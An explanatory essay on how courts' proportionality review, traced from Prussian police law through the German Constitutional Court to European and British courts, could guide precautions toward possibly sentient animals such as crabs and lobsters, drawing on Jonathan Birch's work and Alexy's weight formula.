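# Legal proportionality as a model for precautions toward beings that may be sentient

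## The problem and the basic terms

Proportionality is a standard that courts use to decide whether a government may restrict a right. German courts, the Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights all use versions of it. The term is also used in a debate in philosophy and animal-welfare policy about beings that may be able to suffer, including crabs, insects, unresponsive patients with brain injuries and perhaps some future computer systems. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) makes proportionality central to that debate. He argues that when nobody can settle whether a being feels anything, people should still take precautions on its behalf, in proportion to the risk.

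Most legal rights can be limited, because the state could hardly govern otherwise, but a right would be worth little if any public purpose were enough to restrict it. Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a restriction is justified. The government has to give its reasons, and the court checks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure can serve it, whether a milder measure would serve it equally well, and whether the gain justifies the loss. The court judges only the specific measure, including how strict it is, so it can strike down a total ban and leave the legislature free to pass a licensing rule with the same aim.

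### Two rules for crabs and lobsters

Suppose a legislature is considering two rules for crabs and lobsters, which cooks commonly drop alive into boiling water. Rule A requires anyone who boils a crab or lobster to stun it first. Rule B bans the sale of crabs and lobsters. The details about the animals and the trade are true of Britain.

Rule A would cost the large firms little. According to *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), a statement by the trade body the Shellfish Association of Great Britain, all the major British processors already use electrical stunners, and the main supermarkets stopped selling live crustaceans many years ago. The expense would fall on fishmongers, restaurants and caterers, who would have to buy stunners and learn to use them. Cooks boil crustaceans alive mainly for food safety, according to FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK*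 (2026). Rule A is compatible with that aim, since a stunned animal can still be alive when it reaches the pot. Rule B would cost everyone in the trade money, from fishing crews to restaurants, and people who like lobster would have to go without it.

Boiling takes time to kill an animal. Fregin and Bickmeyer, whose work Birch describes, recorded nervous activity in animals as they went into boiling water. Intense activity lasted well over a minute and sometimes up to two and a half minutes. Roth and Øines reached the same upper figure by heating crabs gradually, noting the internal temperature at which they stopped responding, and working out how long a crab in boiling water would take to reach it. Killing the animals in a home freezer takes more than an hour, while a trained person can kill a crab with two spikes, or a lobster with a cut along its chain of nerve centres, in about ten seconds.

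The effect of stunning on the animal is less clear. Fregin and Bickmeyer tested a leading commercial stunner on lobsters and crayfish. It set off a seizure-like surge of neural activity, and the animals did not respond to touch for ten to sixty minutes. Crayfish boiled after the seizure had a much weaker neural response than unstunned crayfish, but they still had one. An unresponsive animal may be unconscious, or it may be paralysed and still feeling something. Nobody knows which is true, or what the animal experiences during the seizure, if anything.

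Scientists also disagree about whether a crab or lobster feels anything. In 2021 a team led by Birch reviewed more than three hundred studies for the British government, covering octopuses and their relatives as well as decapods (ten-legged crustaceans, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). In one group of experiments, researchers at the University of Bordeaux let crayfish explore a maze with lit and dark arms. Crayfish stressed with electric fields became much less willing to enter the lit arms, but chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug made for humans, restored their willingness. The Bordeaux team called the underlying state "anxiety-like", and Birch counts it as relevant evidence but not as proof that a crayfish feels anxious. Crabs can also learn by association, and decapods have brain regions that combine information from several senses and that neuroscientists link to learning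 and memory. A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still hold that the animals feel nothing.

### Sentience, sentience candidates and precautions

Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Some writers use the word more broadly, for the capacity to have any experience at all. On the narrower definition, a creature that experienced only something like television static would not be sentient unless the static felt pleasant or unpleasant to it. Sentience does not require intelligence, language or a sense of self. Reacting to damage is not enough to make a creature sentient, because nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli, could in principle function without any feeling. A sentient being has at least an interest in not suffering.

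Legislators who wait for proof of sentience will wait indefinitely, so Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes that they ask whether a being is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. For a being to qualify, the evidence must make its sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions against them.

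The first condition requires positive evidence, but it does not require that sentience be likely. The science is so immature that everything would qualify if it were enough that sentience could not be ruled out. Single-celled organisms and disconnected spinal cords do not qualify. The second condition excludes beings about which scientists know so little that any precaution would be guesswork. Birch reads the evidence as showing that crabs, lobsters and crayfish are sentience candidates, but that penaeid shrimps, a family that includes the animal often sold as the king prawn, are not yet. Birch calls these shrimps an "investigation priority" and asks for urgent research.

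Birch acknowledges that "irresponsible to ignore" contains a value judgement. Two people could agree about every experiment on crabs and still disagree about whether a crab is a sentience candidate, because one is more troubled by the risk of overlooking a suffering animal.

A precaution is a measure that people take against a possible harm before anyone has established that the harm exists. Rule A and Rule B are both precautions, and so is a leaflet asking chefs to be considerate.

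### Four kinds of doubt

A legislator who hesitates over Rule A could be in doubt about any of these:

1. Status: whether a crab has any interests at all. If it is not sentient, there is no suffering for the rule to prevent.
2. Severity: how bad the harm is, supposing there is someone to suffer it. Two and a half minutes of nervous activity gives a duration, but not an intensity, and the crab may lose consciousness before the activity stops.
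3. Effectiveness: whether the measure would reduce the harm. Stunning might bring unconsciousness, or it might paralyse an animal that goes on feeling.
4. Cost: what the measure takes from people, in money, work, freedom or food.

A person can have one of these doubts without the other. A vet might be sure that lobsters suffer but doubt that the stunner helps, while a restaurant owner might think that the stunner works perfectly but that lobsters feel nothing. Both would vote against Rule A, but different evidence would change their minds. Better recordings from stunned lobsters might persuade the vet but would not persuade the restaurant owner. There is less doubt that Rule B would work, since a restaurant cannot boil a lobster that nobody may sell to it, but there is much more to argue about on cost.

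Birch resists combining all four into one calculation. Such a calculation would multiply the probability that a crab is sentient by the suffering if it is, and by the share of that suffering the rule removes, then compare the product with the cost. Status would be one more factor in the product. If the probability of sentience were one in five and stunning removed half the suffering, Rule A would be worth a tenth of what it would be worth with a certainly sentient crab and a perfect stunner. Birch objects that people have their own degrees of belief about crabs, but there are no agreed probabilities to use, and there is no uncontroversial unit for comparing a crab's pain with a fishmonger's expenses.

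One disagreement falls outside the list because it is about values, and experiments on crayfish cannot settle it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Birch quotes, grants that invertebrates have beliefs and desires but holds that it is not wrong to disregard their suffering. He suspects that most ordinary people agree. However, in a YouGov poll that FoodNavigator cites, 65% of British consumers opposed boiling crustaceans alive. This is some evidence against his guess, although people may be less willing to pay to end a practice than to oppose it in a poll.

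Courts routinely assess the severity of a harm, the effectiveness of a measure and the burden it imposes. If a government closes a factory because of a suspected pollutant, the judges will hear experts on how toxic the substance is, whether a filter would have been enough, and how the closure affects the owner and the workforce. Nobody asks whether the neighbours can be harmed, because they are persons, already have constitutional rights, and can describe their symptoms to the court.

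When a being's status is in doubt, some other body has usually settled the question before lawyers consider it, as happened with crabs in Britain. The government's first draft of what became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covered only vertebrates. After welfare organisations objected, the government commissioned the review from Birch's team. The team found little evidence about penaeid shrimps but recommended including all decapods anyway, partly because officials would struggle with a law that split the group along an unfamiliar taxonomic line. The government accepted the recommendation, so the Act settled the legal status of every decapod, including some whose sentience scientists had barely begun to study.

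Since then the argument in Britain has been a familiar legal one. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises a letter in which the Animal Law Foundation and others press the Welsh Government to act. The regulations on killing animals already forbid avoidable suffering. The signatories argue that because boiling takes minutes and quick methods of killing exist, the suffering is avoidable and boiling alive is already unlawful. Their argument depends on the severity of the suffering and the available alternatives, and they can rely on the 2022 Act for the animals' status. (In December 2025 the British government promised guidance saying that live boiling is not an acceptable method.) A lawyer in Spain or France could not make the same argument because, as the Shellfish Association of Great Britain notes, European Union animal-welfare law does not count crustaceans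 as animals.

Hospital cases bring judges closer to the status question. But Birch observes that when someone challenges a decision to switch off life support for a brain-dead patient, the court can rely on firm scientific agreement that sentience does not survive the death of the brain, and the serious dispute is about whether the doctors diagnosed brain death correctly. The status question is harder for patients with other brain injuries. Kate Bainbridge was unresponsive for about five months after an inflammation of the brain, and the people treating her presumed that she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described the fear and pain of having her airway suctioned. Her testimony resolved the status question in her own case, but only after the harm, and a lobster can never give such testimony.

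### Why caution needs a measure

The usual advice for such cases is to err on the side of caution. Its best-known official form is the precautionary principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, Birch (2017) adapted the wording to animals, replacing environmental damage with bad welfare outcomes and general uncertainty with uncertainty about sentience.

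Following the philosopher Stephen John, Birch split the principle into a rule about evidence and a rule about action. The evidence rule set a deliberately low bar. One credible indicator of sentience, from a sound experiment on one species, would be enough to protect that species' whole order. Birch argued that without a bar, the law would treat every animal as sentient, including laboratory worms, and hardly any research could make a difference. Under the action rule, once the evidence meets the bar, legislators should bring the animals within animal-protection law. They should ask how to prevent the harm most cost-effectively, not whether preventing it is worth it compared with their other goals.

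In the case of the two bills, the legislature ought to protect crabs and lobsters if they meet the principle's threshold, but the principle does not settle whether it should do so by Rule A or by Rule B. Asking which rule is cost-effective helps only once somebody has fixed the aim. A stunner seems very cost-effective if the aim is to spare the animals two minutes in boiling water. But if the aim is to spare them everything that fishing, transport and slaughter may do to them, Rule A achieves little of it and Rule B achieves much more.

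By 2024 Birch himself was complaining that almost anything, from the tiniest gesture to an outrageously expensive programme, can pass as erring on the side of caution. He credits Colin Klein, who wrote a commentary on the 2017 paper, with urging him to think harder about proportionality.

Birch argues for leaning towards caution because the two possible mistakes are unequal. Treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do it terrible harm, whereas treating an unfeeling thing as sentient mostly wastes some effort. This seems right for Rule A but is much less convincing for Rule B, because if crabs feel nothing, the ban has taken away people's livelihoods for nobody's benefit. Birch accepts that very burdensome precautions can do harm, and that weak evidence cannot justify radical measures. The inequality between the mistakes is therefore a good reason to take some precaution, but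 it does little to settle how strong that precaution should be.

Birch's own guide is a set of four questions, the PARC tests, for a panel of ordinary citizens to debate. He expects a ban on boiling without stunning to pass them, and he would go further than Rule A by adding a quick mechanical kill after stunning and before boiling. His proposals include a ban on octopus farming but not a ban on selling crabs.

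Courts have spent decades matching the strength of a measure to the strength of the reasons for it, often on poor evidence. That experience makes their method an attractive model. But they developed it for cases where someone on each side certainly has something to lose. The question is how much of it still works when we don't know whether a being is sentient, and so whether it has anything to lose.

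The answer may depend on who invokes the test. The owner of a lobster boat could use it in the usual way, to protect people from excessive restrictions, and challenge Rule B on the ground that stunning would have been enough. Someone acting for the lobsters could use the same test to argue that Rule A does too little for them, or that a legislature which passed neither rule had failed them. Doubt about the lobsters' status helps the boat owner because it weakens the case for the ban, but it makes the advocate's case harder to bring, since a court may want to know whether there is anyone to protect before it asks whether the protection is sufficient.

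## Origins and the four stages of proportionality review

Proportionality began as a limit on the police. In nineteenth-century Prussia, the police relied on a broad 1794 statute that tasked them with averting dangers and did not mention proportionality. In the Kreuzberg decision of 14 June 1882, the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court struck down a Berlin police rule that capped building heights to protect the view of a monument. According to Arai-Takahashi's *Proportionality*, after that decision the court examined whether police measures went beyond what their objective required. This also helped judges detect bad faith, because if a measure could not serve its official aim, the police had probably been pursuing another one.

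After the Second World War, the German Federal Constitutional Court applied proportionality review to laws passed by parliament. The court derived the principle from the rule of law and the nature of fundamental rights, although the German constitution, the Basic Law, does not mention it.

### The Pharmacy judgment

The most important step came in a 1958 case. The authorities had refused a man a licence to open a pharmacy in the Bavarian village of Traunreut because the existing one could supply the inhabitants. He relied on the constitutional freedom to choose and practise a profession. The Bavarian government replied that without a limit on numbers, pharmacies would compete so fiercely that some would break the rules on prescriptions, quality control and staff training to stay in business. It also feared that a larger supply of medicines would lead people to take more of them, and some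 to become addicted.

*Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment* (Petersen, 2014) recounts that the court answered mostly with facts. The court considered a glut unlikely because opening a pharmacy takes a large investment, and pharmacists first work out whether it will be profitable. Switzerland did not limit the number of pharmacies, and its pharmacies worked well. If competition made professionals neglect their duties, the court reasoned, the same should be true of doctors, but the legislature had not limited their numbers. Pharmacists might also break the rules out of greed, even if the state protected them from competition. The court concluded that closer supervision and less paperwork would protect the public better and restrict pharmacists less.

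The judges suspected that the scheme's real purpose was to protect existing pharmacies from newcomers. They made no finding about motives, but they took the suspicion as a reason to examine the law strictly. They also wrote that a court must carefully balance the competing interests. They did not have to decide whether public health was worth more than a man's freedom to open a pharmacy, because Bavaria's scheme was not needed for public health.

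### The spread of the test

The test passed from Germany to the Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Supreme Court of Canada set out its own version in *R v Oakes* (1986), a case about a statute that presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs intended to sell them. British law formally recognised proportionality only in 2001, shortly after the Human Rights Act came into force, according to Lord Reed's *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (2026).

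The leading British case is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The government had shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets as part of its sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this was a proportionate way to protect the national interest. Reed, now the court's president, adopted a four-part test modelled on *Oakes*. According to Petersen, the United States Supreme Court is probably the only major court that still refuses to use proportionality openly.

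German law students learn the proportionality test as a sequence of four stages. A lecture slide in Durner's *Der Grundsatz der Verhältnismäßigkeit* lists them as legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing. Once someone shows that a measure restricts one of their rights, the court goes through the stages in order. In the textbook version, a measure that fails any stage is unlawful.

Petersen (2015), in *Verhältnismäßigkeit als Rationalitätskontrolle*, provides rough figures for how often German laws fail at each stage. He classified 241 decisions in which the Constitutional Court had struck down a law, leaving out some groups of cases, such as those decided only on equal treatment. His percentages are shares of the laws that failed, so they don't show how likely a law under review is to fail. They also don't add up to a hundred, because some decisions rested on several grounds and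 many on grounds outside the four stages, such as vague drafting.

### Legitimate aim

The government states what the measure is for, and the court asks whether a state may pursue that purpose at all. At later stages, the court considers how important the purpose is and whether the measure will achieve it.

Few laws fail at this stage, since most governments can name some public benefit. Petersen found such failures in 4.2% of the decisions he studied, or about ten laws. These laws typically served a private interest or rested on a prejudice. In 1965 the court struck down rules that let churches collect tax from people who were not members, some of whom had only married a member. In 1973 it struck down a ban on marrying a parent's former sexual partner, in the case of a woman who wanted to marry her mother's former partner. The court could find only religious morality behind the ban, and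 a secular state may not restrict freedom on that basis.

Rule A, which requires cooks to stun a crab or lobster before boiling it, and Rule B, which bans the sale of both animals, should both pass, because protecting animals is an ordinary public purpose. Doubt about whether crabs are sentient makes that purpose harder to state, though. If the aim is to prevent suffering in crabs, there may be no suffering to prevent. The legislature could avoid this problem by stating its aim as reducing the risk that crabs suffer. That risk exists on present evidence, even if crabs turn out not to be sentient. Governments also act on risk when they restrict a suspected poison before anyone has proved it toxic.

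Much of the later argument depends on whether the legislature aims only to prevent animals from being boiled while they may still feel, or also to spare them the harms of fishing, transport and slaughter.

A suspicious judge might look at who gains from Rule A. The rule would cost the major processors almost nothing, while their smaller competitors would have to buy stunners. This resembles the pattern that worried the judges in the Pharmacy case. It would be a reason to look harder at the claim that only a stunner will do, though it would not make the aim illegitimate.

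### Suitability

At the suitability stage, the court asks only whether the measure can advance its aim in any way. According to Arai-Takahashi, the German court intervenes only if a measure was completely unsuitable when the legislature chose it, and very few measures have failed. Those that did include a ban on agencies that arranged shared car journeys and a requirement that retailers prove they had expert knowledge of the goods they sold. If the facts change later, the legislature must amend or repeal the law, but the change does not make its original forecast unlawful.

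The person who challenges the law therefore has the harder task and must do more than show that the measure may not work. Petersen counts suitability and necessity together, at 19.5% of the decisions in his sample, or about 47 laws.

One of the laws that failed proportionality review was meant to protect animals. It banned sellers from sending live animals cash on delivery, because a buyer who refused to pay would send the animal back on a second long journey. The court accepted the aim but found that only a tiny fraction of shipments came back, some of them because the address was wrong or nobody was at home. The ban also covered express deliveries, although an ordinary delivery often took longer than an express delivery and its return combined. The law therefore did not restrict many long journeys. The legislature had also failed to consult the trades concerned, and some of its factual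 claims had turned out to be wrong. The court held that the connection between the ban and animal health was too weak.

Rule A would probably survive this stage. Stunned crayfish show a weaker neural response, which is some evidence that stunning helps. A court would need much firmer evidence that the stunner doesn't work before it could call the rule completely unsuitable. If researchers later proved that stunning only paralyses the animals, the legislature would have to change the rule.

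Rule B plainly does something for its aim. But if the legislature has chosen the narrow aim, the rule has the same weakness as the cash-on-delivery ban. It would forbid the sale of crabs that processors already stun, as well as those that cooks boil alive. The restaurant trade would ask how many of the animals sold in a year are boiled without stunning. If the number is small, most of the ban does nothing for its aim. The broad aim would remove this objection, since every crab on sale has been through fishing and transport.

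If crabs feel nothing, both rules are useless. But at the suitability stage the court requires only that a measure might help, so a realistic possibility of sentience is more than enough. This test is sensible when judges doubt whether a filter will remove a pollutant, but too lenient when they doubt whether a being is sentient. Taken literally, it would allow a law protecting yeast, since nobody can prove that the law achieves nothing. Judges would surely reject such a law, but to do so they would need a rule about how much positive evidence of sentience is enough, and the suitability stage doesn't contain one. Birch's idea of a sentience candidate could supply it.

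### Necessity

At the necessity stage, the court looks for an alternative that would restrict the right less and asks whether it would serve the aim at least as well. A law fails only if an alternative meets both conditions. In the Pharmacy case, closer supervision was both less restrictive and more effective than the limit on numbers. In a later case about health warnings on tobacco packets, the court found no less restrictive measure that would protect health equally well, so the warnings passed this test.

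The "equally effective" condition is hard to meet. Petersen (2020) explains in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality* that the court gives the legislature the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether the alternative would work as well, so a measure rarely fails at this stage. The 47 laws in his earlier count are consistent with this, because that figure also covers suitability and goes back to the 1950s. Suitability and necessity together account for about a quarter of the laws struck down in the first three decades, but under 5% of the 22 laws struck down in the early 2010s.

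The burden of proof depends on the right at stake. In the strictest form of review, as Arai-Takahashi describes it, the state must demonstrate that no less harmful measure existed. Courts come closest to this when the state restricts civil and political rights. Economic rights usually get weaker protection. In cases about economic rights, the court has demanded that an alternative's effectiveness be established "unambiguously in every respect", which comes close to putting the burden on the person bringing the case.

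A fishmonger's claim is economic. German law divides restrictions on a profession into three levels: rules about how people practise it, personal requirements for entering it, such as a qualification, and barriers outside applicants' control, such as a limit on the number of pharmacies. Rule A concerns how people do their work, so a court would review it lightly. Rule B is harder to place. A fishmonger could sell cod instead, but a fisherman whose boat and gear are only good for crabs would lose his trade, and he could argue for the strict review that the Traunreut pharmacist received.

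#### When nobody can measure the effect

Suppose a fishmonger challenges Rule A and says that chilling would work just as well. He would keep the crab on ice until it stopped moving, and then boil it. This is milder for him, since he already has ice and would not have to buy a stunner. The court would then have to decide whether chilling spares the crab as much suffering as stunning does.

Nobody can measure the suffering in either case, so the experts would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how long the animal responds to touch or how much nervous activity remains when it goes into the water. These signs can conflict. Suppose a chilled crab takes forty minutes to go still and a stunned crab takes one second. If the cold merely makes the crab sluggish while the electric shock is agony, chilling may still be the easier death. Stillness is also unreliable evidence, because either crab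 might be unable to move but still able to feel.

In a dispute about factory filters, the court could send someone to measure the smoke. With crabs, the result depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. The fishmonger loses if he must show unambiguously that chilling is equally effective, and the state loses on the same evidence if it must show that chilling is less effective. A rule about the burden of proof normally settles the few cases in which the evidence is inconclusive, but the evidence about crabs is inconclusive in nearly every case, so the rule would decide most of them.

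Judges can compare stunning with chilling by assuming that crabs feel, without deciding whether they do. If crabs are not sentient, the two methods are equally useless, and if they are, one may be better than the other. The doubt matters only when the proposed alternative is to have no rule. If crabs feel nothing, doing nothing is as effective as stunning and much cheaper. But the fishmonger would have to establish that crabs feel nothing, which he can't do any more than the legislature can establish the opposite. Under the German approach, Rule A would probably survive both challenges.

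#### Rule B and the milder alternative

The owner of a lobster boat would challenge Rule B by pointing to Rule A, which is milder because he could go on fishing. But it is not certain that stunning works, whereas a ban on sales reliably keeps crabs out of restaurant pots. Rule A may therefore be less effective, and because this doubt counts in the legislature's favour, the ban passes. This result is uncomfortable because the less anyone knows about the stunner, the safer the total ban is from challenge, although better knowledge might have shown that the ban was excessive.

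The boat owner has a better alternative in Birch's proposal, a quick mechanical kill after stunning, since a dead crab cannot suffer in the pot. This would achieve the narrow aim almost as well as a ban. The government could still reply that some cooks would do it badly or skip it when nobody was watching, and that inspectors can check a fish counter more easily than a kitchen. Under the German test, the stricter measure can survive even if the alternative is only slightly less effective. If the legislature has chosen the broad aim, the boat owner's argument fails because no method of killing reduces the harms of capture and transport.

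### Balancing

If a measure passes the first three stages, the court moves to the balancing stage and considers how badly the measure affects the people it restricts, how important the aim is and how much the measure advances it. If the loss outweighs the gain, the measure is unlawful even though nothing milder would have worked as well. Arai-Takahashi notes that the Basic Law gives no guidance on how to compare interests of different kinds. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has since expressed the comparison as a ratio called the weight formula.

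In one German case, a lower court ordered a brain examination for a man accused of a minor offence. The procedure, pneumoencephalography, is extremely painful and makes the brain's structure visible on an X-ray. The Constitutional Court overturned the order because the harm to his body was out of proportion to such a minor offence.

That ruling was against another court, and the judges were much slower to use balancing against parliament. Between 1951 and 1977 they struck down only four laws by balancing. The first, struck down in 1962, applied shop closing hours to vending machines, which were profitable only if they ran all night and which posed no threat to the shops. From 1978 to 2012, balancing featured in about a third of the decisions that struck down a law. Petersen argues that the early court could not risk looking political. In the 1950s Konrad Adenauer's government attacked the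 court's authority and considered plans to gain more influence over the choice of judges. By the late 1970s the court had wide public support, and lawyers had become used to balancing.

Over the whole period, balancing accounts for 24.9% of Petersen's 241 decisions (60 laws), more than any other ground. Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang (2020), in *Proportionality Analysis by the German Federal Constitutional Court*, report a much larger lead. In their sample, balancing caused the vast majority of failures, and failures at the earlier stages were rare. They drew their sample differently, so combining the two counts would be a mistake. Petersen's figure also depends on his definition of balancing, which includes every proportionality argument that did not belong to another stage.

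What the judges do under this heading is more modest than the name suggests. Petersen read all the decisions in which the court had used the last stage against a law, and found that more than 85% fell into one or more of four groups:

1. The aim was acceptable, but the wrong person was paying for it. The state of Hesse required publishers to give free copies of their books to state libraries, which was a heavy burden on a publisher of expensive art catalogues with small print runs. The court required compensation.
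2. The law pursued its aim inconsistently. One statute required courts to publish the names of people who had lost their legal capacity through drinking or squandering money, supposedly to protect those who did business with them. These were only a tenth of all cases of incapacity, and nobody published the rest. The court inferred that the real purpose was to stigmatise.
3. The law did little for its aim that a milder one would not have done. Hoof-care workers had to qualify as farriers, although they could simply have referred difficult horses to a farrier. The full qualification might have had some marginal benefit, so the milder rule was not strictly "equally effective", but the burden outweighed that benefit.
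4. The law was sound in general but too hard on a small group. The art publisher belongs here as well, because the court required compensation only for unusually costly books.

The court does not tell parliament in any of these groups that its aim was not worth pursuing. Judging by past cases, a German court reviewing Rule B would be more likely to demand compensation or a transition period for the boat owner, or to ask why the legislature banned crabs and lobsters but not crayfish, for which there is similar evidence. It would be less likely to find for him by weighing his livelihood against the possible pain of lobsters. The judges could also reconsider the argument about stunning at this stage. Rule A failed as an alternative under necessity because it might be slightly less effective than a ban, but in balancing, the court can ask whether the ban's slight and uncertain advantage justifies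 closing down a trade.

The stages are less separate in practice than in theory. In 2008 the German court heard the case of a transgender woman who had been married since 1952. The law would recognise her as a woman only if she divorced, because the legislature wanted to prevent marriages between people of the same sex. Germany already had civil unions for same-sex couples, so turning the marriage into a civil union would have met the aim and spared the couple a divorce. Petersen calls this a textbook case for necessity, but the court decided it by balancing. The German study by Kremnitzer and colleagues also found that in half of the rare cases where a measure failed at an earlier stage, the judges went on to balancing anyway. Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang (2020) compared Germany with Canada, South Africa, Israel, Poland and India in *Comparative and Empirical Insights into Judicial Practice*,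 and found that several courts did not keep to a strict sequence. They think this is an improvement, because what judges learn at one stage can inform another.

### How the other European versions differ

The Court of Justice of the European Union usually considers a measure's aim, suitability and necessity, without treating balancing as a separate stage. Its strictness depends on whose measure it is reviewing. When a member state restricts trade with the rest of the Union, the court applies the necessity test quite strictly, partly because such restrictions often protect domestic producers. When the Union's own institutions make complex political, economic or scientific choices, the court generally intervenes only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. If Germany alone adopted Rule B and French lobster exporters challenged it, Germany would have to show why stunning was not enough.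 The court would be much less likely to strike down the same ban if it were adopted for the whole Union.

The Strasbourg court works from the text of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows states to restrict rights such as privacy and free expression if the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the purposes the Convention lists. Reed describes the court's approach as less structured than the British one. Its judgments repeat the same general principles almost word for word and then apply them to the facts, so lawyers on both sides of a case can often find Strasbourg decisions in their favour. The court also leaves national authorities some room for judgement, called the margin of appreciation. It is more tolerant of hardship than the German decisions would suggest, because it lets a state adopt a general rule for a defined situation even if the rule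 is harsh on some of the people it covers. Under this approach, a small restaurant that sells six lobsters a year could not expect an exemption from Rule A merely because a stunner costs more than the restaurant earns from lobsters.

British judges use four questions much like the German stages, but in the third they ask whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective", so the alternative may be somewhat less effective. This gives the boat owner a good chance against Rule B at the necessity stage, since he can admit that stunning is imperfect and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The judges would then have to decide how much possible suffering in a lobster is acceptable, a value judgement that German judges leave until the balancing stage. The British remedy is weaker, however, because a court that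 finds an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention can formally declare this but cannot strike the Act down.

British courts had accepted the first three questions by 2001 but did not clearly acknowledge the fourth, balancing, until *Bank Mellat*. To explain why balancing is essential, Reed cites the former Canadian Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, who observed that the first three questions all start from the law's purpose and only the fourth takes full account of how the law affects people. In Reed's formulation, the importance of the objective counts only to the extent that the measure will contribute to it. In a challenge to Rule B, the boat owner could prove his losses from his accounts, while the government would have to estimate how much suffering the ban prevents without knowing whether lobsters suffer.

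## How much certainty a restriction requires

In a 1979 case about company boards, the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected both striking down every law whose factual basis was unproved and accepting whatever parliament believed. Under the first approach, the boat owner would be sure to win a challenge to Rule B, the ban on selling crabs and lobsters, and under the second he would be sure to lose.

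### The Codetermination judgment

A 1976 law gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. These boards appoint and oversee the managers. Shareholders kept a slight advantage because their side could choose the chair, who had a second vote in a tie. Nine companies and 29 employers' associations challenged the law. They expected it to damage the companies and the wider economy, while parliament had assumed it would not.

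Nobody could know who was right, because the effects depended on whether the two sides would cooperate in good faith, which a law can encourage but not bring about. They also depended on future growth, new technology and changing public attitudes.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (1979), to use the court's German name, held that uncertainty about a law's effects does not stop parliament from passing it, even if the law is far-reaching. But uncertainty does not put parliament's forecast beyond review either. A forecast is a judgement of probability, and parliament must be able to show what it rests on. How much room parliament has depends above all on the subject matter, on how far anyone can reach a reliable judgement about it, and on the importance of the interests at stake. The court had already been reviewing forecasts at three levels of strictness, and a summary by the legal publisher Haufe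 lists earlier cases for each:

1. Evident error: the judges intervene only if parliament's assessment was plainly wrong. They had used this level in 1973 for a treaty between West and East Germany.
2. Plausibility: parliament must have made a proper and defensible assessment of the evidence it could get. The judges had used this level for laws on flour mills.
3. Intensive review: the judges examine the substance of the forecast themselves. They had done so in the Pharmacy case, and in cases about abortion and life imprisonment.

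The court found parliament's forecast about company boards plausible, so it did not have to decide whether the evident-error test would have been enough. Parliament did not need to show that the law's effects were foreseeable with sufficient probability, especially because neither life nor personal liberty was at stake.

Under these factors, a German parliament would have considerable latitude in regulating the treatment of crabs. A firm scientific answer is unlikely soon, and the people affected could lose money or work but not their lives or liberty. The latitude would differ between the two rules, however. In *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Martin Borowski suggests reviewing light restrictions for evident error, moderate ones for plausibility and severe ones intensively. His suggestion concerns the Constitutional Court's review of other courts' judgments. If the judges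 also applied it to statutes, they would review Rule A, the stunning requirement, only to see whether it is plainly wrong to think that crabs may suffer. For Rule B, they would examine the crayfish experiments themselves and find them inconclusive.

### Alexy's two laws of balancing

The 1979 judgment gave judges a list of factors but no method for combining them. Robert Alexy offered a more definite answer in defending balancing against its critics. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had written that judges weigh interests either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit, and the constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink had written that balancing comes down to subjective decisions. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) replies that judges can grade losses as light, moderate or serious and give reasons for the grades.

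One of his examples is the case about health warnings on tobacco packets. Having to print a warning is a light restriction on the manufacturer, whereas a ban on all tobacco products would be a serious one. Because the health risks of smoking are serious, the light restriction is easy to justify, and the court called the result obvious.

His other main example involves no costs or statistics. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious restriction on free expression, because it might make the magazine more timid in future. "Born Murderer" was part of a running joke that also called the federal president a "born Citizen", so the court held that the harm to the officer was moderate at most and could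 not justify the award. "Cripple" was a serious humiliation, and the court let the award stand for that insult because the loss was serious on both sides.

Alexy calls the rule behind these cases the law of balancing, or the substantive law of balancing to distinguish it from a second, epistemic law of balancing. Under the substantive law, the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Under the epistemic law, the more serious an interference with a constitutional right is, the more certain its underlying premises must be.

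In *Principios formales*, Alexy (2014) allows a state to restrict rights on uncertain premises, though he gives those premises less weight. Such premises may turn out to be false, and he accepts that rights, taken alone, require certainty. But certainty about the facts is almost never available in commercial, security or environmental law, and a parliament that had to wait for it could hardly legislate there.

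### The weight formula

Alexy combines the two laws in a ratio:

W = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)

The letter i stands for the restricted right and j for the competing aim. W, without a single letter attached, is the result: the weight of the right relative to the aim in this particular case. The other symbols have these meanings:

- I_i is the intensity of the interference, or how badly the measure affects the right.
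- I_j is the importance of the aim in this case. Alexy measures it by asking how badly the aim would suffer if the state left the right alone.
- W_i and W_j are abstract weights, which the right and the aim have apart from any particular case. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. Often the two weights are equal and cancel out.
- R_i and R_j are the reliability of the premises on each side.

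Intensity is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious, and abstract weights can use the same scale. Reliability is 1 if the premises are certain or reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. Alexy took the three reliability grades from the three levels of review in the Codetermination judgment.

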